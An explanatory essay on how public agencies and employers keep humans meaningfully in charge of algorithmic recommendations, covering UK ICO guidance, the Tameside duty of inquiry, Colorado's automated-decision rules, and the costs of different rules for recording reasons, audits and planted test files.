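In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, came close to requiring proof that staff had thought before accepting an algorithm's recommendation. It said reviewers should have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation and should not "routinely" apply it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.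 The Home Office, by contrast, tells some of its managers to report when there are "too many" rejections.

The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, the ICO expects a trained person with the power to change the outcome to review every decision, and it doesn't accept spot checks as a substitute. It also asks for clear records. An organisation that records reasons only for overrides would have its worst records for decisions that follow the algorithm, which are the most likely to look automated.

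### The duty to inquire before deciding

British officials also have a duty, older than these tools, to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. It was set out in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, a case reported in 1977, and it applies equally whether an official accepts or overrides a recommendation. An official who accepts a detention recommendation without opening the file may well breach the duty, and writing a reason would not cure the breach if she still hadn't looked at the file.

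*AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's advice to councils, warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain the source, relevance or quality of the key inputs. This could matter for a tool like Poland's, whose scoring is secret even from the staff who use it.

Courts give officials a lot of discretion, though. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats the duty of inquiry as part of the test of rationality, and a court will normally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries were enough. The standard may be higher when someone's liberty is at stake. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, discusses a recent case, *R (AH and IS) v SSHD*, which suggests that the Home Secretary has a stricter duty of inquiry in certain detention decisions.

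A detainee who wants to rely on the duty has to show what the official failed to find out. He can examine the written reason for an override, but if the official followed the algorithm without giving a reason, the detainee may learn only that someone clicked a button at a particular time.

### Colorado's presumption

In Colorado, the employer has to produce the evidence. On 19 November 2026, the state's attorney general adopted rules for a law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the central rule. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a candidate, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the output is "presumed to Materially Influence" that decision.

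The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who made the decision independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In an example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at each candidate's score, studies work samples and interviews everyone. She can probably rebut the presumption if there is evidence of her review, but she can't if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

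If the law covers a tool, the employer must explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must provide one within 45 days, and AI may not assist the reviewer. An employer that wants to avoid these duties therefore has a reason to document when its recruiters agreed with the score.

An override also helps the employer, because the listed evidence includes a decision that was "not consistent" with the tool's output. This is almost the opposite of naviHealth's reported target. But it could encourage employers to make a few overrides for show, which would harm any high-scoring applicant rejected for that purpose.

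The rules are weaker in practice than they sound. They aren't yet final, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers get 60 days to fix a violation. A court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated. Employers can rebut it with interview notes and calendars, without asking recruiters to write reasons for following or overriding the tool.

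### Asking for reasons more evenly

An organisation can go further than the law and change its own form. Suppose an official makes 200 decisions a week, overrides the tool in 5 percent of them and takes three minutes to write each reason. The table compares four rules, and its last column shows how much longer she spends writing, on average, for an override than for an acceptance.

| Decisions that need a reason | Reasons a week | Time a week | Extra time for an override |
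|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 10 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Every decision | 200 | 10 hours | None |
| Overrides and a random 5% of acceptances | About 20 | About 1 hour | 2 minutes 51 seconds |
| A random 5% of all decisions | 10 | 30 minutes | None |

Requiring a reason for every decision removes the incentive to accept the algorithm's recommendation, and it helped the students who had to justify both accepting and rejecting an AI's suggestions. But ten hours is a quarter of a 40-hour week, and unless the agency hires more people, much of that time will be taken from reading files. The agency could save some of it by requiring reasons only when the outcome harms somebody, much as California requires a clinician only for denials of care. If 50 of the 200 decisions harmed somebody, writing the reasons would take two and a half hours.

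Also requiring reasons for a random 5 percent of acceptances would add only half an hour to the time the one-sided rule takes, and managers would see some reasons for accepting. But it would barely even out the burden, because giving reasons would take the official nine seconds on average when she accepts and still take three minutes when she overrides.

The last rule in the table takes no more time than the one-sided rule and doesn't favour either choice. But the agency would read the reason for only one override every two weeks, so it would lose most of the reports that might reveal a fault in the tool. An agency that trusts its staff but not its data might reasonably prefer to keep asking about every override.

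The timing of a random request for reasons also matters. If the official learns which ten cases need a reason before she opens them, she can take care over those and give the rest little scrutiny. She has to be ready to explain any of her decisions if the request appears only after she has chosen.

People can get around all of these rules with stock phrases. Hospital staff typed "CCCC" to get past an alert, and an official who hasn't read the file can now have a language model write a plausible reason for following or overriding the algorithm. Such a reason might look better to an auditor than an honest one.

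### Looking for bad acceptances

In a random audit, a second person decides the case again and the agency compares the results, so the check doesn't rely on the official's own account. If this takes ten minutes a file, checking 5 percent of one official's acceptances takes a little over an hour and a half a week. If 4 percent of her acceptances are wrong, the auditor will find one mistake every two or three weeks. That is too few to judge her by, but an office with 50 such officials would find about 19 a week, enough for the agency to notice if the number doubled.

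The EDPS points out that sampling finds mistakes after they may have done harm, and doesn't help people whose cases fall outside the sample. It recommends more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Low-confidence cases are often marginal ones, where the burden of justifying an override is most likely to have changed the decision. The auditor should decide each case before she sees the algorithm's recommendation or the first official's choice.

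Another remedy is for officials to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this "cognitive forcing" and suggests using it to test whether reviewers have enough room for discretion. It also makes deference much easier to see. If an official writes "release", sees a recommendation to detain and then detains, the record shows that she changed her mind, whereas an ordinary log would show only that she agreed with the recommendation.

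The official may be right to change her mind after seeing the recommendation, since it is evidence. The agency could ask her for a reason whenever her first judgement differs from the recommendation, whichever she finally chooses, so that she cannot avoid the writing by following the tool. If the two differ in 30 of her 200 cases, and she follows the tool in 20 of those and overrides it in 10, she writes 30 reasons. At three minutes each, they take an hour and a half.

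Forming the first judgement is the greater burden. If deciding from scratch takes five minutes longer than checking the tool's answer, 200 cases will take nearly 17 hours more, which could cancel out the time the tool was supposed to save. Doing it for only ten randomly chosen cases would add 50 minutes. An official can also defeat the method and avoid the form by guessing what the tool will recommend and entering that first. If she defers to the tool and the decision later goes wrong, a record that her first judgement was right could be awkward for her. This might make her think harder about deferring, but it would also give her a reason to make the first entry vague.

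Planted errors can test whether staff are paying attention. At X-ray checkpoints, a system called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The Dutch authority suggests that organisations test reviewers in a similar way, by giving them misleading data or outputs and seeing whether they disagree. It compares this to mystery shopping.

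Testing officials with invented files has one big advantage over checking real cases, because the organisation knows the right answer. If a court invents a file in which the tool has counted another man's convictions, an official who accepts the resulting recommendation to detain has plainly made a mistake. Two invented files a week, at ten minutes each, would take an official 20 minutes a week and give 24 results in 12 weeks. Somebody would also have to write convincing files and withdraw them before anyone acted on them.

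However, a planted error needs a clear right answer, so it will usually be obvious. An official could catch every wrong conviction and still accept doubtful recommendations to avoid filling in the form. Staff may also learn to recognise the fakes, or resent them. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly, so testing them this way could reduce the disagreement it is meant to encourage.

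(A designer can also withhold recommendations in uncertain cases, which leaves the official nothing to override.)

### Protecting people who override

None of these methods removes the fear of punishment. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that in Poland, a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would "have to explain themselves". The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

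The Dutch authority says a reviewer should have the power to go against the algorithm and should not be punished for making a mistake. It adds that incorrect decisions may still have consequences, but leaves employers to decide when. A workable policy might protect an official who had read the file and gave an honest reason, even if the outcome was terrible, but not one who overrode the tool out of prejudice or without reading the file. It would be fairer to protect careful acceptances in the same way, because otherwise the policy might make overriding the safer choice for a lazy official.

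The EDPS checklist also covers whether operators can halt a whole system if they suspect a general fault, without risk of reprisal, and whether failures lead to an investigation of their causes instead of a search for a scapegoat. Staff who could halt the system after spotting a faulty rule would not have to reject the same bad recommendation one file at a time.

Such a promise takes almost no staff time, but it reduces the employer's power to discipline people and can't bind voters or juries. It also doesn't shorten the form, so the up-front burden stays the same. Staff may not believe the promise, particularly if their manager still asks each month why they reject so many recommendations.

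### Making the agency justify the tool

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. He objects to something more basic than the design of the form, the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Most research suggests they can't do it reliably. The oversight then does harm by making a faulty tool look acceptable. An agency can adopt the tool because a human will have the last word, and the agency and the vendor can blame that human when the tool fails.

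Australia's Robodebt scheme, as the EDPS describes it, fits this criticism. Between 2016 and 2019, the system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and often sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and a better form would have done little to change that.

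The EDPS also describes an experiment by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Making overrides easier would not by itself change those priorities.

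Green proposes that an agency first justify the tool in writing. It would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the tool improves people's decisions. If the tool violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted, the agency should not use it, with or without a human reviewer. The agency would then publish the justification, and could use the tool only after public review and approval.

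The proposal might have stopped the Polish profiling tool, because the ministry would have had to defend its secret formula before clerks used it. It would also apply to the override form. An agency that wanted staff to give reasons only for overrides would need evidence that this improved decisions. Hardly any such evidence exists, so the agency would probably have to run a trial first.

Approval also has weaknesses. An agency can write a vague justification, and the public may approve a bad tool because it is promoted as tough on fraud or crime. Systems also change after approval. Under the EDPS checklist, institutions should reconsider their oversight whenever they update the system, since an update can make staff training obsolete.

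Even a well-justified tool will be wrong about some people. In Allegheny County, for example, a study of the model before launch might well have missed the database fault whose effects hotline workers partly corrected. Green doesn't want to abandon human oversight, and he cites the philosopher Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. He objects to treating oversight as a reason to adopt a tool that couldn't otherwise be defended.

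The EDPS similarly writes that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, an organisation should fix the problem before putting it into production. But a rule that requires people to justify only their overrides can hide this sign of trouble by discouraging them from intervening.

These measures require staff, and some agencies have fewer than they used to. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that at a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, rejected the usual insistence on keeping a human in the loop. "I think that's untenable in our industry or in ..." he said, because "we just don't have the resources anymore." He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. An adviser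 at US Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of keeping humans involved.

Rojas was talking about AI tools and network security, not benefits or detention, so his remark doesn't show that his department has stopped reviewing decisions about individuals. But a benefits office with the same cuts might be tempted to have staff accept a tool's recommendations without giving them time to read the files. Under the ICO's draft guidance, that would hardly count as meaningful involvement. Green would ask the office to show that the tool was fit to use with so little review, and to do without it if it couldn't.
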